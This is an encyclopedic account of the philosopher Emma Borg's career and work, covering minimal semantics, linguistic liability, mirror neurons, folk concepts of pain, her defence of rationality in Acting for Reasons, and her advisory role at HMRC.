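# Emma Borg: academic career and work on meaning, mind and large language models

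## Education, academic posts and field of research

Emma Borg is a British philosopher of language and mind. She has been a professor at the Institute of Philosophy in the University of London since January 2024. Her best-known position is minimal semantics, the view that a sentence's words and their arrangement give it a literal meaning that is true or false of the world, with only rule-governed help from context. She defends this view in two books, *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and *Pursuing Meaning* (2012). The biography on her website also lists the philosophy of mind, where she works on rationality, action and chronic pain, and business ethics, where she asks what private firms owe to society. *Acting for Reasons* (2024) belongs to the philosophy of mind. More recently she has written about whether the outputs of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT,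 mean anything.

### Education

Borg entered King's College London to read English but, as she told Richard Marshall in an interview for the magazine *3:AM*, did not like it at all because there seemed to be no wrong answers. She considered art history until she learned that the first year would require German and Italian. Her only other A-level subject (A-levels are the English school-leaving examinations) was ethics and religious studies, so after a term of English she asked the philosophy department whether it had room for her. It did, and she found that philosophy combined the writing of an arts degree with "the rigour and objectivity of a science".

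Mark Sainsbury was the first person to teach Borg the philosophy of language. She told Bruno Mölder in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures* (2025) that she was drawn to questions about what gives any expression its meaning, and about names that nobody bears. "Hamlet" and "Pegasus" mean something, even though neither Hamlet nor Pegasus exists. Richard Sorabji taught her Greek philosophy at King's. She also bought and loved Paul Grice's *Studies in the Way of Words*, a book about the difference between what people say and what they mean. She still sees Grice's example of a letter of reference, in which the writer says one thing and means another, as a model of what philosophy can do with an everyday event that most people would overlook.

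She then took an MPhil and a PhD at University College London. Her graduate work dealt mostly with expressions such as "that fish", "this bottle", "I" and "today", which draw part of their meaning from the situation in which they are used. Her first papers were on the same topic. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Emma Borg* lists "Complex Demonstratives" in 2000, "Pointing at Jack, Talking about Jill" in 2001 and "Deferred Demonstratives" in 2002. The last two are about cases where a speaker points at one thing to talk about another. Such expressions later posed a problem for her own theory of meaning, which changed the direction of her career.

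### Reading

Borg joined the philosophy department at the University of Reading in 1998, straight from graduate school. According to her website, she completed her doctorate before the appointment, but an older author's note, The Portobello Bookshop's *Emma Borg*, places her arrival shortly before she completed it. Her first class, for about a hundred first-year students, was on poetry in Plato's *Republic*, a subject she said she knew almost nothing about.

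The department was strongest in ethics at the time, but her new colleagues were willing to question work on language closely. She attributes this to a way of arguing that analytic philosophers share whatever their topic. She told Mölder that she did not become really interested in what speakers convey and what their listeners keep track of until she was at Reading. The work she is known for came out of that interest.

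In December 2005, soon after her first book, Borg won a Philip Leverhulme Prize worth £50,000, one of 26 awarded that year, according to the University of Reading's *Distinguished award for Reading philosopher* (2005). The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gives these prizes to young scholars at UK universities who already have an international standing and whose best work it expects is still to come. Borg planned to spend hers on "the overarching questions of the structure of the human mind". The interest in the mind behind her 2024 book on why people act therefore goes back at least to the prize.

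She later served as Head of the Philosophy Department. According to the Reading Centre for Cognition Research's *People* page, she was also a visiting professor at the Rutgers Centre for Cognitive Science and the Institute of Advanced Studies in London, White Distinguished Visiting Professor at the University of Chicago, and an associate investigator at an Australian research centre on cognition and its disorders at Macquarie University. The Rutgers and Macquarie posts fit her interest in working alongside psychologists.

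### The Centre for Cognition Research

Borg helped to build the Centre for Cognition Research at the University of Reading, which opened in 2012 with her as director. The centre brought philosophers together with psychologists, linguists, engineers and cybernetics researchers to study human intelligence. Most members came from the philosophy department and the School of Psychology and Clinical Language Sciences. Nat Hansen, a philosopher of language who runs experiments, became joint director with Borg in March 2021.

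Much of the Reading Centre for Cognition Research's work involved bringing together people from different departments. It ran a seminar series every summer, trained early-career researchers in disciplines other than their own, gave small sums for exploratory work and helped its members apply for grants. In 2013 Borg held funding for eight seminars on mirror neurons, the brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and how they might bear on empathy and intellectual humility. That year she also won £25,941 from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, for two conferences and a series of online exchanges with Peking University on how far meaning depends on context. When the pandemic closed the campus in 2020, the summer seminar moved online as a reading group on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

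The research on pain is the clearest example of collaboration between philosophy and psychology at Reading. It began with four small grants in 2016 and 2017, totalling £8,439, two of which were held jointly with the pain researcher Tim Salomons. A two-day conference on pain and belief followed in June 2018. A joint board of the university and the local health service then provided £46,017 for a project on chronic pain that ran in 2020 and 2021. According to the University of Reading's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, Borg and Hansen worked on the project with staff from psychology and from the pain management unit of the Royal Berkshire Hospital.

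That document is the philosophy department's submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the exercise by which the UK grades university research. It credits the Centre and a sister centre for ethics and political philosophy with a department-wide rise in co-authored works, from four entered in the previous exercise to 17 in this one. The claim calls for some caution, because departments write these statements to earn a good grade and the count covers all of Reading's philosophers. A policy of funding collaboration, with a fund of about £30,000, must also have contributed. The money for the pain project is more direct evidence, because a board that included the health service had to judge the philosophers' part in it worth funding.

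Borg thinks the line between philosophy and other fields is somewhat artificial, and says she is not much interested in philosophy that ignores them. But in her view, experimenters often move too fast from a striking result to a large claim about human nature. The philosopher's job is then to ask exactly how the evidence is supposed to support that claim.

### The Leverhulme fellowship and the move to London

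In February 2020 the Reading Centre for Cognition Research announced that the Leverhulme Trust had awarded Borg a Major Research Fellowship, worth £64,897, for a project titled "Who's in control? Re-examining agency in a world of bias". The Centre said the project would explore "the extent to which our actions can be considered rational or irrational". The fellowship began in October 2020 and was originally planned to last three years, but Borg's website gives September 2024 as the end, so its last nine months came after she left Reading for London in January 2024.

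*Acting for Reasons* came out in the year the fellowship ended. That November, Borg gave the Gottlob Frege Lectures on reasons for action at the University of Tartu in Estonia. She returned to language in her next book, *A Very Short Introduction to Meaning* (2025), which she wrote with Sarah Fisher, a former postdoctoral researcher at the Reading centre.

### Advising the tax authority

Outside the university, Borg advises HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority. In January 2021 she announced in *News*, the Reading centre's bulletin, that she had become an independent adviser to HMRC's Professional Standards Committee. The committee oversees how HMRC runs the tax system and whether it applies its policies in line with its stated values. According to HMRC's *PSC Year in Review 2024 to 2025*, the committee's members are HMRC executives, two non-executive directors and a handful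 of outsiders from banking, academia and the tax profession.

Borg is a philosopher of language, but her work is also relevant to this role. The Reading Centre for Cognition Research said that she would bring her knowledge of decision-making, communication and business ethics to the question of how HMRC's actions affect public trust. The government's biography, *Professor Emma Borg*, gives more emphasis to her business ethics, particularly her work on the 2007 to 2008 financial crisis and on corporate scandals.

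Some of the committee's work has been close to Borg's academic interests. In April 2025 it heard about GOV.UK Chat, an experimental LLM meant to answer the public's questions from government web pages. Borg wrote the review of the meeting, which HMRC (2025) published with the chair's summary. The committee liked the project but warned that it might be impossible to eliminate false answers from such a system, and that people would probably rely on the chatbot without checking. A taxpayer who acted on a wrong answer might then have a "legitimate expectation", a legal claim to be treated as the authority had led them to expect. The committee advised working through possible failures in advance and deciding what HMRC would do about each.

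The subject came up again a year later in Borg's review of the April 2026 meeting. As summarised by HMRC (2026), the review describes a proposal to give the benefit of the doubt to anyone who queries information produced by an AI system. Both reviews report the committee's comments collectively, so they do not show which points were Borg's. As a philosopher, Borg has also studied who is responsible for a false statement. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists her 2021 chapter "Exploring Linguistic Liability", about speakers' responsibility for the truth of what they say.

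### The vocabulary of her field

In the University of Reading's *International Women's Day*, Borg said she specialises in the difference between literal and communicated meaning, and in what people might have in their minds that makes it possible to understand a language. Philosophers divide the first topic into semantics, the study of what words and sentences literally mean, and pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey by using sentences in particular situations. One example Borg gave Marshall is "Some of the class are here". Semantics deals with its literal content, that some members of the class are present. Pragmatics deals with what else a speaker might convey by saying it, such as that a group on a school trip can now head to the coach. Everyone in the field accepts that speakers convey more than their sentences literally mean, but they disagree about where literal meaning stops.

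Borg describes the literal part in terms of truth conditions, which are the way the world would have to be for a sentence to be true. "Marge loves Homer" is true if Marge loves Homer. "Homer loves Marge" uses the same words in a different order and has different truth conditions. A person can know a sentence's truth conditions without knowing whether it is true, so someone who has never met the couple can understand both sentences. Borg places herself in what she calls a "fairly old-fashioned tradition" that makes truth central to how language works. Other philosophers and linguists, including Noam Chomsky, reject this tradition.

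The words alone do not settle the truth conditions of some sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* defines an indexical as an expression whose content varies from one context of use to another. "I am hungry" is about Ann when Ann says it and about Ben when Ben does. Demonstratives, such as "this" and "that", vary in the same way, so "That fish is fresh" may be about a different fish at each market stall.

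A simple rule fixes the reference of "I" and "today": "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "today" to the day on which they speak. "That" has no such simple rule. If a speaker facing a row of bottles says "that bottle", a listener seems to need the speaker's intention, meaning what the speaker wants to refer to or get across, to know which bottle it is.

This is awkward for anyone who holds, as Borg does, that literal meaning comes from words and their arrangement, because an intention is a state of mind that no dictionary or grammar lists. Borg told Mölder that this worry led her to ask how people gain access to one another's mental states, and then whether people really act on their beliefs and desires.

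## The defence of literal meaning in the books of 2004 and 2012

### The milk in the fridge

Borg explained her position to Mölder with an example from the philosopher Charles Travis. Someone making tea asks whether there is any milk, and a friend answers, "There is milk in the fridge." The tea-maker opens the fridge and finds only a small puddle of milk on the bottom shelf. Did the friend say something true?

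Travis suggests that the friend said something false. The tea-maker wanted milk for tea, so in that situation the friend's words amounted to the claim that the fridge held milk suitable for tea. This verdict is contextualist, meaning that it takes the situation to enrich what a sentence literally expresses, as contextualists think often happens, even where no word in the sentence calls for the addition. Borg agrees that the conversation went wrong, but she thinks the sentence was literally true because there was milk in the fridge. In her view, the friend was unhelpful, which is a matter for pragmatics.

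Behind her verdict is minimal semantics, which Borg defines in *Pursuing Meaning* by four claims. Allyson Mount (2012), in a review of *Pursuing Meaning*, lists them:

1. Every well-formed declarative sentence has a content that is true or false.
2. The sentence's words and grammatical structure fully determine that content.
3. Only a limited number of expressions in a language are sensitive to context.
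4. A hearer can recover the content without knowing what the current speaker intends.

The first two are traditional in formal work on meaning, and Borg sees the other two as following from them. Context still affects literal content, but only where a word or a piece of grammar requires it, as "I" and the past tense do. Nothing in "There is milk in the fridge" requires a purpose for the milk, so the tea is not part of the literal content.

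### What a theory of meaning is for

Borg built her first book, *Minimal Semantics* (2004), around a question that comes before the dispute over milk, which is what someone could do with a working theory of meaning for a language. Her answer starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never encountered. She gave Marshall the example "Every evening my pet chinchilla likes to eat seven blueberries". Nobody could have stored the meaning of every sentence in advance, because there is no limit to how many there are. A speaker can always turn "the father of Aristotle" into "the father of the father of Aristotle". People must therefore work out what a new sentence means from its words and how they are combined. Borg follows the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who concluded that a theory of meaning should describe the information that makes this possible.

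She then limits the theory to that job. Other philosophers had wanted a theory of meaning to show what kinds of thing exist, or how people know about them. Borg rejects both demands and, more controversially, the demand that it explain how people communicate. She doubts that one theory could cover both communication and literal meaning. To work out what a speaker is trying to convey, a hearer may need to draw on anything they know about the speaker, the occasion or the world, and must settle for the best explanation they can find, whereas the literal meaning of a sentence follows by rule from a fixed stock of words and grammar.

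The division also fits a view of the mind that Borg takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In this view, some mental abilities belong to modules, specialised systems that use a narrow range of information without drawing on the rest of what a person knows. Borg proposes that one such module handles literal meaning. In her phrase, understanding a language is "word-reading and not mind-reading". On her account, a hearer can start thinking about what the speaker means before finishing with the literal meaning. Someone may hear "and" as "and then" halfway through a sentence, and may never consciously consider the literal content. But information from these guesses about the speaker cannot flow back into the module.

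Reviewers questioned how much the argument from modules proves. Stephen Pulman, a linguist at Oxford who reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, asked why a module should not produce an incomplete proposition, which general reasoning would then fill in. This objection still has force, because a system can produce all its output by rule without every output being complete enough to be true or false. Borg also accepts that the mind may not be modular, and leaves the matter to other sciences. Mount later found the argument from modules nearly circular, since it will persuade only readers who already think that understanding is a kind of computation.

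### "Jill is ready" and "that bottle"

Pulman's doubt matters most for sentences that seem unfinished. "Jill is ready" is grammatical, but until a listener knows what she is ready for, there may seem to be nothing to judge true or false. Borg's solution, explained in *Explanatory roles for minimal content* (Borg 2017), is that the mental dictionary entry for "ready" has two slots, one for the person and one for what the person is ready for. If the sentence leaves the second slot empty, its literal content is that Jill is ready for something. That content is complete, though it is so easily true that people would rarely have reason to say it.

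Borg treats some of these sentences differently. In the 2012 book she allows that some contain a hidden context-sensitive element and others an ambiguous word, and that sometimes the feeling of incompleteness is simply a mistake. Mount found this part of the book ad hoc, but granted that the phenomenon may be messy. Borg's best counter-argument is that the feeling is unreliable. She had used Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relation", in a draft of the 2017 paper. One reviewer thought that all the sentences in the draft were complete, but the philosopher Jennifer Saul had classed Clinton's as incomplete. If experts cannot agree on which sentences are incomplete, the category is a weak basis for rejecting minimal semantics. However, the clear cases still need an explanation even if experts disagree about borderline ones, and sentences with "ready" are among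 the clearest.

Demonstratives are a problem for the fourth claim, that hearers need no access to the speaker's intentions. In response, Borg separates what fixes the reference of "that bottle" from what a hearer must know to understand it. The speaker's intention may well settle which bottle the words refer to. But in Borg's view, a hearer need only apply the rule for using "that", which philosophers call its character, to the utterance to grasp its literal content. The hearer then understands the speaker to be talking about whichever bottle this particular use of "that bottle" picks out. Someone who overhears "That bottle is empty" through a closed door can understand the sentence in this sense without knowing which bottle it is.

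Mount thinks Borg's arguments are at their weakest here. The content is supposed to be about one particular bottle, so it is odd to say that someone grasps it if they could not pick that bottle out of a row. The eavesdropper does understand something, since they could go in and check whether the bottle is empty once someone pointed to it. But a contextualist can agree and say that the eavesdropper grasps the meaning of the words at first and the proposition only later. Borg's account of demonstratives is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to prefer her description of the case.

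### Cappelen and Lepore

In 2005, a year after Borg's first book, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defended a similar view in *Insensitive Semantics*, in large part by attacking the opposing view. According to Kent Bach's *The Excluded Middle* (2006), they argued that anyone who lets context enrich some sentences must let it enrich all of them, and that this extreme position is untenable. Bach replied that they had missed a third option, on which words and grammar determine a sentence's content, but that content is sometimes less than a full proposition. This option is close to Pulman's suggestion, and it also challenges Borg's view.

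Borg (2007), in *Minimalism versus Contextualism in Semantics*, sided with Cappelen and Lepore overall but complained that their minimalism was not minimal enough. They emphasise how few expressions are context-sensitive. Borg thinks it is more important how context affects a sentence's content, which must be by rule and without inferring what the speaker has in mind. Cappelen and Lepore let a speaker's intentions help determine what "that" contributes to a sentence. They also say that "Jill is ready" expresses just the proposition that Jill is ready, and leave it to metaphysics to say what being ready consists in. Borg instead interprets it as "Jill is ready for something". She says more than they do about how hearers understand sentences, which also makes her version easier to attack.

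### *Pursuing Meaning* and the rival views

When Borg wrote *Minimal Semantics*, she saw the debate as mainly between two sides. By 2012 there were more, and she wrote *Pursuing Meaning* partly to sort them. Indexicalists, such as Jason Stanley, agree with Borg that context enters only through the words and grammar, but think that all or nearly all expressions have a context-sensitive element, often hidden. Contextualists think context can also add material that nothing in the sentence marks. Relativists think the content stays the same while its truth varies with the standards for judging it. Occasionalists, of whom Travis is the leading figure, think that words express nothing true or false until someone uses them on a particular occasion. In *Semantic content and utterance context*, Borg and Fisher place such views on a spectrum from "formalist" theories, on which words and sentences have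 stable meanings of their own, to "use-based" ones.

Borg argues that the middle of this spectrum is unstable. If someone says "John's cart is red", a contextualist may want the literal content to specify how John is related to the cart, so that the sentence means that the cart John is pushing is red. But the literal content could then seemingly also specify that he is pushing it outside the mall, or really hard on the pavement near the river. The speaker might even be conveying that the cart is the colour of a Ferrari, which everyone would count as merely implied. Borg sees no principled place to stop once literal content includes material that nothing in the sentence marks. She holds that context may affect semantic content only where the sentence's words or syntax provide for it. She thinks the only other stable position is a fully use-based theory like Travis's.

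One way contextualists have proposed to draw the line is to see whether the extra material still makes a difference when the sentence is put after "if". Borg replies that sarcasm passes this test, as in "if you have one more brilliant idea like that then you'll be fired", and nobody thinks that sarcasm is literal meaning. The reply works against the test, but one of Borg's own examples is awkward for her. If Jill drank five beers and drove home, she can be charged with drink-driving; if she drove home and drank five beers, she cannot. Borg accepts that these two conditionals differ in their truth conditions and that people can tell this without knowing the context. Yet on her view the meaning of "and" does not include order, so the two should be equivalent. She could say that people are judging what a speaker would convey by each sentence, but she would then have to explain why their judgements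 vary so little across contexts.

Ambiguous words raise a related difficulty. Borg allows hearers to work out which meaning of a word is being used before they arrive at the literal content. In *Minimal Semantics and Word Sense Disambiguation*, Luca Gasparri (2014) objects that the way people do this is incompatible with her claim that they can recover literal content from linguistic information alone. To tell whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside, a hearer often relies on knowing what the conversation is about. Gasparri considers several replies Borg could make and finds none conclusive. The problem is serious because it concerns a use of context that she herself permits.

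### Word meaning

If sentences get their literal content from words, the words need stable meanings too. Noam Chomsky has argued that words do not simply stand for things in the world. "London" refers to a stretch of land in "London covers an area of over 500km²" and to its inhabitants in a sentence about the city's ethnic communities, and no single object seems to be both. Chomsky and his followers conclude that semantics should describe relations inside the speaker's mind, and that only people connect words to the world, by using them. Borg answers that Chomsky sets too high a standard for what counts as a real object, because a thing can depend on human interests and still be real.

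In the last chapter of *Pursuing Meaning*, Borg proposes organizational lexical semantics. A word still stands for something, but its dictionary entry also holds information about how it behaves, such as which words it can combine with or what follows from it. This would help explain why some words are synonyms and others have several related senses. Fodor and Lepore had objected that if word meanings are complex, sentence meanings can no longer be built up from them. Borg replies that the extra information organises the vocabulary but does not divide a word's meaning into parts. She does not claim that the proposal must be right. Mount thought that it defended minimal semantics successfully but made Borg sound more like an indexicalist than the earlier chapters had led readers to expect.

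Finding out what a word literally means is also a practical problem. Borg's *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* (2024) discusses a dispute over a 1988 British tax law that gave an allowance to any "widow". A widower, Mr Wilkinson, argued that the word covered him too. The court disagreed, and Lord Hoffmann said that no reasonable reader could take "widow" to mean a surviving spouse of either sex. In harder cases, Borg recommends combining speakers' own judgements with dictionaries, surveys and searches of large collections of text. She and three colleagues tried the last method on "hate speech", using a collection of about 38 billion words and a smaller one of 255 news reports. They found that the public applies the term to hatred based on gender, which UK law does not. Such searches can correct one person's impression of how people use a word, but they cannot show that the word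 has the same meaning in every context, which occasionalists deny.

### The charge that minimal contents do no work

Borg told Marshall that she used to regard incomplete sentences as the main problem for her view, but now thinks people are really put off by a different objection: even if minimal contents exist, it is unclear what they are for. Someone who looks into a kitchen and says "There is nothing to eat" conveys that it contains nothing they want to eat. The minimal content is that there is nothing to eat anywhere. The speaker does not mean this, the hearer does not consider it, and nobody would call the speaker a liar because there is some cabbage soup next door.

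Three of Borg's critics object on different grounds. François Recanati holds that what a speaker says must be something that ordinary participants in the conversation are aware of, and that they are rarely aware of minimal contents. Robyn Carston, reviewing *Minimal Semantics*, asked why the meaning of a sentence has to be true or false when speakers nearly always adjust it in use. Stephen Levinson objects that if a semantic theory gives the wrong result for a sentence, its defender can always say that pragmatics corrects it afterwards, so no judgement about truth could count against the theory.

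In the 2012 book Borg conceded that minimal contents do not match people's judgements about what a speaker has said, but argued that a semantic theory need not capture those judgements. Mount thought that she then needed to find some other use for minimal contents, and that she had not fully done so. Borg later decided that she had conceded too much. In the 2017 paper she argues that "what is said" covers several things, and that she had been thinking of only one of them, the content that a listener could fairly report. If someone answers an invitation to a rehearsal with "I've got a meeting", a listener may report that they said they couldn't come. That is not the minimal content, but contextualists do not count it as literal content either. Borg suggests that it is better to sort contents by what a speaker can be held to.

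One of Borg's main examples comes from Saul. A rich fundamentalist will leave her money to Jack only if he has lived by Christian teaching. A friend of Jack's, who knows that his children were born before his wedding, tells her, "Jack got married and had two children." The friend has misled her, but most people hesitate to call it a lie, which makes sense if the sentence literally means only that both things happened, in either order. A contextualist could reply that the literal content happens to be this minimal one in such an unusual conversation. But the fundamentalist cares about exactly the order of events, so by contextualist principles she should hear it as part of what the friend said. The argument is good, though Borg does not claim that people can lie only with minimal contents. Many would say that someone lies if they are asked whether they have eaten and answer "I've had breakfast"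 when they have had none that day. Borg thinks such cases are more open to dispute.

Courts rely on literal content too. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had tried to trade a gun for drugs, and the law added five years to the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. The Supreme Court ruled that trading the gun was using it, because the statute did not require the gun to be used as a weapon. Borg argues that, whether or not the ruling was correct, nobody could follow the judges' reasoning or disagree with it without grasping what the words cover, apart from what people usually have in mind when they talk about using a gun.

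She also cites experiments with children. Adults tend to hear "some" as "some but not all", while children more often accept "some" where "all" would be true. In a study by Leah Paltiel-Gedalyovich, even nine-year-olds accepted "Big Bird is wearing a scarf or a hat" nearly half the time when he was wearing both, while the adults all rejected it. These children judged the sentences by something like their minimal content. Together with the lying cases, this is enough to answer the general objection that such contents have no use. It helps less with incomplete sentences, because "some", "or" and "and" occur in sentences that nearly everyone agrees are complete. The results therefore do not show that anyone ever needs the proposition that Jill is ready for something.

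### Linguistic liability

Borg developed the idea of linguistic liability, or responsibility for the truth of what one says, in the 2021 chapter with Patrick Connolly. In her 2024 article she restates the central distinction between strict liability, which is all or nothing and attaches to the literal content of the sentence, and conversational liability, which comes in degrees and attaches to the further things a speaker conveys. If someone turns down a friend's invitation to lunch by saying "The train leaves at 11am", the friend has no complaint when it leaves at 10.56. But a passenger who hears the same sentence from a railway enquiry line, and arrives at 10.57 to see the train pulling out, has good reason to complain.

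Borg uses a British murder trial to show how much can depend on whether listeners hold a speaker to the literal content or to the idiom. The prosecution alleged that Derek Bentley, who was hanged in 1953, had called "Let him have it, Chris" to an armed accomplice after a policeman asked for the gun. The prosecution took the words as an incitement to shoot. Bentley's lawyers denied that he had said them, and argued that if he had, he meant that Chris should hand over the gun. Borg does not offer a rule for choosing between the two standards, and says that the conditions for applying each are complex and hard to state.

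That gap matters when experiments test the theory. In *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, Alison Hall and Diana Mazzarella (2023) gave participants a story in which they were managers who needed to know whether an employee, Marie, had prepared for an interview. One assistant wrote "Marie is ready for the interview", another wrote the incomplete sentence "Marie is ready", and a third hinted by writing "You should interview Marie first". Each participant saw two of the replies, learned that the message was false and that the assistants had a motive to deceive, and then chose which of the two to ask about kindergartens. Across this story and two others like it, only 8 of 39 people chose the assistant who wrote the incomplete sentence over the one who hinted. In three other stories, the sentence was complete and the false part was an optional addition, and people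 showed no clear preference between that assistant and the one who hinted.

Hall and Mazzarella conclude, against Borg, that the minimal content for which people hold speakers liable includes what Marie is ready for. On Borg's account, the assistant literally said only that Marie was ready for something, which was probably true. The experiment is not decisive. When the alternative was the assistant who had stated the same falsehood in full, again only 8 of 39 participants chose the one who had used the incomplete sentence. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that participants may have been punishing what looked like sly wording, in which case the choices measure more than liability.

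Hall and Mazzarella also note that Borg could say the participants were judging conversational liability and that strict liability works as she describes. She may be right, but this reply works only if she can say beforehand which standard applies in a given situation. Otherwise, she could attribute any unwelcome result to conversational liability, and Levinson's complaint about evidence would apply to her theory of liability as well.

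## Research on mind, action and business ethics

### Mirror neurons and mindreading

Thinking about demonstratives such as "that bottle" had led Borg to ask how people know one another's mental states. Many researchers thought mirror neurons explained this ability, because they respond both to actions an animal performs and to actions it sees.

Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman suggested in 1998 how mirror neurons might help us recognise other people's intentions. On their account, when Ann reaches for a glass to drink from it, her brain forms a plan, and Ben's mirror neurons form the same plan as he watches. Because he can see that Ann is the one moving, he tags the plan as hers and so learns what she intends. In *If mirror neurons are the answer, what was the question?* (2007), Borg objected that one movement can serve many intentions. Someone may grip a cup in the same way to drink from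 it, move it or throw it, so a cell that responds to the grip cannot reveal which they intend. In *More questions for mirror neurons* (2013), she returned to this "intentional worry" and examined two answers to it.

*Mirroring, mindreading and smart behaviour-reading* (Borg, 2017) traces the main reply to experiments with monkeys. In 2005, Fogassi and colleagues found that the pattern of firing differed depending on whether a monkey was reaching for food to put in its mouth or in a container at its shoulder, although the reaches were extremely similar. In 2010, Rochat and colleagues found the same pattern of firing when ordinary pliers and reverse pliers were used to grasp an object, although the two tools require different hand movements. The cells therefore seem to track more than the shape of a movement. This does not show that they track what another animal wants, because an observer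 could learn what usually happens next without any idea of why.

Borg suggests that mirror neurons support something like what she calls smart behaviour-reading, which predicts actions without inferring mental states. If Jill, red-faced and in running clothes, is filling a glass at the tap, one observer might infer that she is thirsty and predict that she will drink. Another might make the same prediction knowing only that people who look like this and fill a glass usually drink from it. Borg thinks that people use both methods. If mirror neurons support behaviour-reading, they are probably tuned largely by experience, or as she puts it, "we predict what we have lived". The proposal assumes that humans have a mirror neuron system like the monkeys', but most of the evidence for one in humans is indirect.

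### What people take pain to be

Borg has also studied how the public thinks about pain. Most scientists and clinicians regard pain as partly mental, and the International Association for the Study of Pain describes it as "always a psychological state". But in experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Justin Sytsma found signs that ordinary people think of pain as a condition of the injured body part, which can exist even when nobody feels it. If people think of pain only in this way, patients and doctors may misunderstand each other, especially about chronic pain with no visible cause.

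In *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?*, Borg and six colleagues (Salomons et al., 2021) tested whether the public can also think of pain as mental. They recruited English speakers online and ran three experiments, with final samples of 96, 82 and 108 participants. Participants read short stories and rated their agreement with a statement about each on a seven-point scale. The researchers recoded the answers so that 1 was the most bodily view of pain and 7 the most mental.

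The first experiment reused four of Sytsma's stories. In one, conjoined twins who share the lower half of their body kick a rock and both shout "Ouch!" Participants leaned towards saying that the twins felt one and the same pain, with an average of 3.04. They also tended to say that an injured patient engrossed in a film still had pain without noticing it. These results largely matched Sytsma's.

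For the second experiment, the team wrote eight stories that separated injury from the experience of pain. In one, Bill groans and clutches his stomach, but doctors find no damage to explain it. In another, an ice skater named Maya has a swollen and bruised wrist that never hurts. In a third, conjoined twins Adam and Zed scrape their shared leg, and Adam says it hurts while Zed insists it doesn't. If pain were simply a condition of the leg, Zed would have it too. For each story, the average answer was on the mental side of the scale.

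The third experiment mixed three stories of each kind. Answers to the bodily stories barely changed, but answers to the others moved towards the middle while staying on the mental side. Salomons and colleagues think the most likely explanation is statistical, since the more extreme averages had more room to move. They also suggest that reminders of injury may make people doubt pain that has no visible cause. They did not test this, but it would matter in a doctor's surgery, where injury is usually the first topic.

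The study shows that people can think of pain as either bodily or mental, so the ordinary concept is not purely bodily. It cannot show which view is more common, because the team wrote the new stories to bring out the mental one. It also leaves open whether people have several ideas of pain or the word "pain" has several related senses. Borg had already explored the first possibility with three of the same colleagues in "Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?" ("polyeidic" means "of many ideas"). She is cautious about how much such surveys can settle. She told Mölder that researchers who want to know what concepts people have should ask them, but that philosophy aims at the truth, which may differ from what most people think.

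### *Acting for Reasons*

In *Acting for Reasons*, Borg (2024) defends common-sense psychology, the view that people generally act for reasons and that their beliefs and desires explain what they do. For example, someone opens the cookie jar because they want a cookie and believe there is one inside. This was long the standard view in philosophy. Borg told Mölder that it is hard to see how anyone could deserve praise or blame if people did not respond to reasons. She wrote the book partly because the opposite view, that people are biased and often irrational, had spread well beyond universities.

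That message comes mainly from research on heuristics and biases, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental short cut. For example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how blurred it looks, which works well enough in clear weather but not in rain. In Kahneman's account, people make most everyday decisions with a fast, automatic system that relies on such short cuts, and use a slow, logical system only occasionally.

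Borg thinks critics of common-sense psychology have been unclear about what these findings are supposed to prove. According to the University of Tartu's *Frege lectures 2024* (2024), she argued there that the data could support at least three arguments, and that there is a reply to each. *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) distinguishes two of them. One is that people often do not try to reason at all, and the other is that they try but make systematic mistakes. Both rely on a demanding standard of rationality, on which a rational person considers all the evidence, follows logic and probability theory, and aims for the best possible result.

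### Linda the bank teller

The best-known experiment in this literature is about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked which is more probable:

1. Linda is a bank teller.
2. Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

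Most people chose the second answer. This must be wrong, because A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. If 20 out of 1,000 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be bank tellers who are also active feminists. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, so the automatic system produces the second answer.

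Borg's alternative draws on pragmatics. Participants try to work out what the experimenter is telling them, as they would in any conversation. They reasonably take the experimenter to be implying that Linda is a feminist, since there would otherwise be little point in describing her activism. This alone does not make them right that the second option is more probable. If all 20 bank tellers are feminists, the two options are equally probable.

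Borg admits this in a footnote and suggests several ways to close the gap. One is that participants hear the first option as "Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist". If 15 of the 20 bank tellers are active feminists and five are not, the second option is three times as probable as the first, and the majority is right. Another is that participants take "more probable" loosely, as a request for the fullest description the evidence supports.

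Either reading would make the majority's answer sensible, but Borg does not show that participants had one of them in mind. Her treatment of the bat-and-ball puzzle is less convincing. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when the answer is five. Borg suggests that they take "$1.00 more" to mean that the bat costs a further $1.00 once they have bought the ball. But people often come to see that 10 cents was a mistake, which would be odd if they had correctly answered a different question. This defence of rationality runs a risk like the one Levinson saw in minimal semantics, because almost any wrong answer would be the right answer to some other question.

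### Rules of thumb as reasons

Borg has a better reply, which does not depend on what participants heard. She told Mölder that heuristics could be habits that involve no reasons, in which case acting on them would be irrational, but they could also be rules of thumb for deciding on limited evidence. Someone who judges Linda by resemblance still bases their answer on the description, so they have a reason for it even though it may be wrong.

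This fits a more modest standard that the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. In Borg's version, rational people may settle for a good-enough result, look at only some of the evidence and use whatever method suits the problem. A person can then deserve praise for choosing a suitable rule of thumb or blame for choosing a poor one.

Borg also doubts that the mind has a separate automatic system. She argues that speed and ease do not distinguish heuristics from logical thinking, since adding 15 and 5 is also fast and effortless. Logical thinking is not the only kind that follows rules either, since "judge blurred objects to be far away" is also a rule. She agrees that some thinking is clearly not logical, but does not think this makes it irrational.

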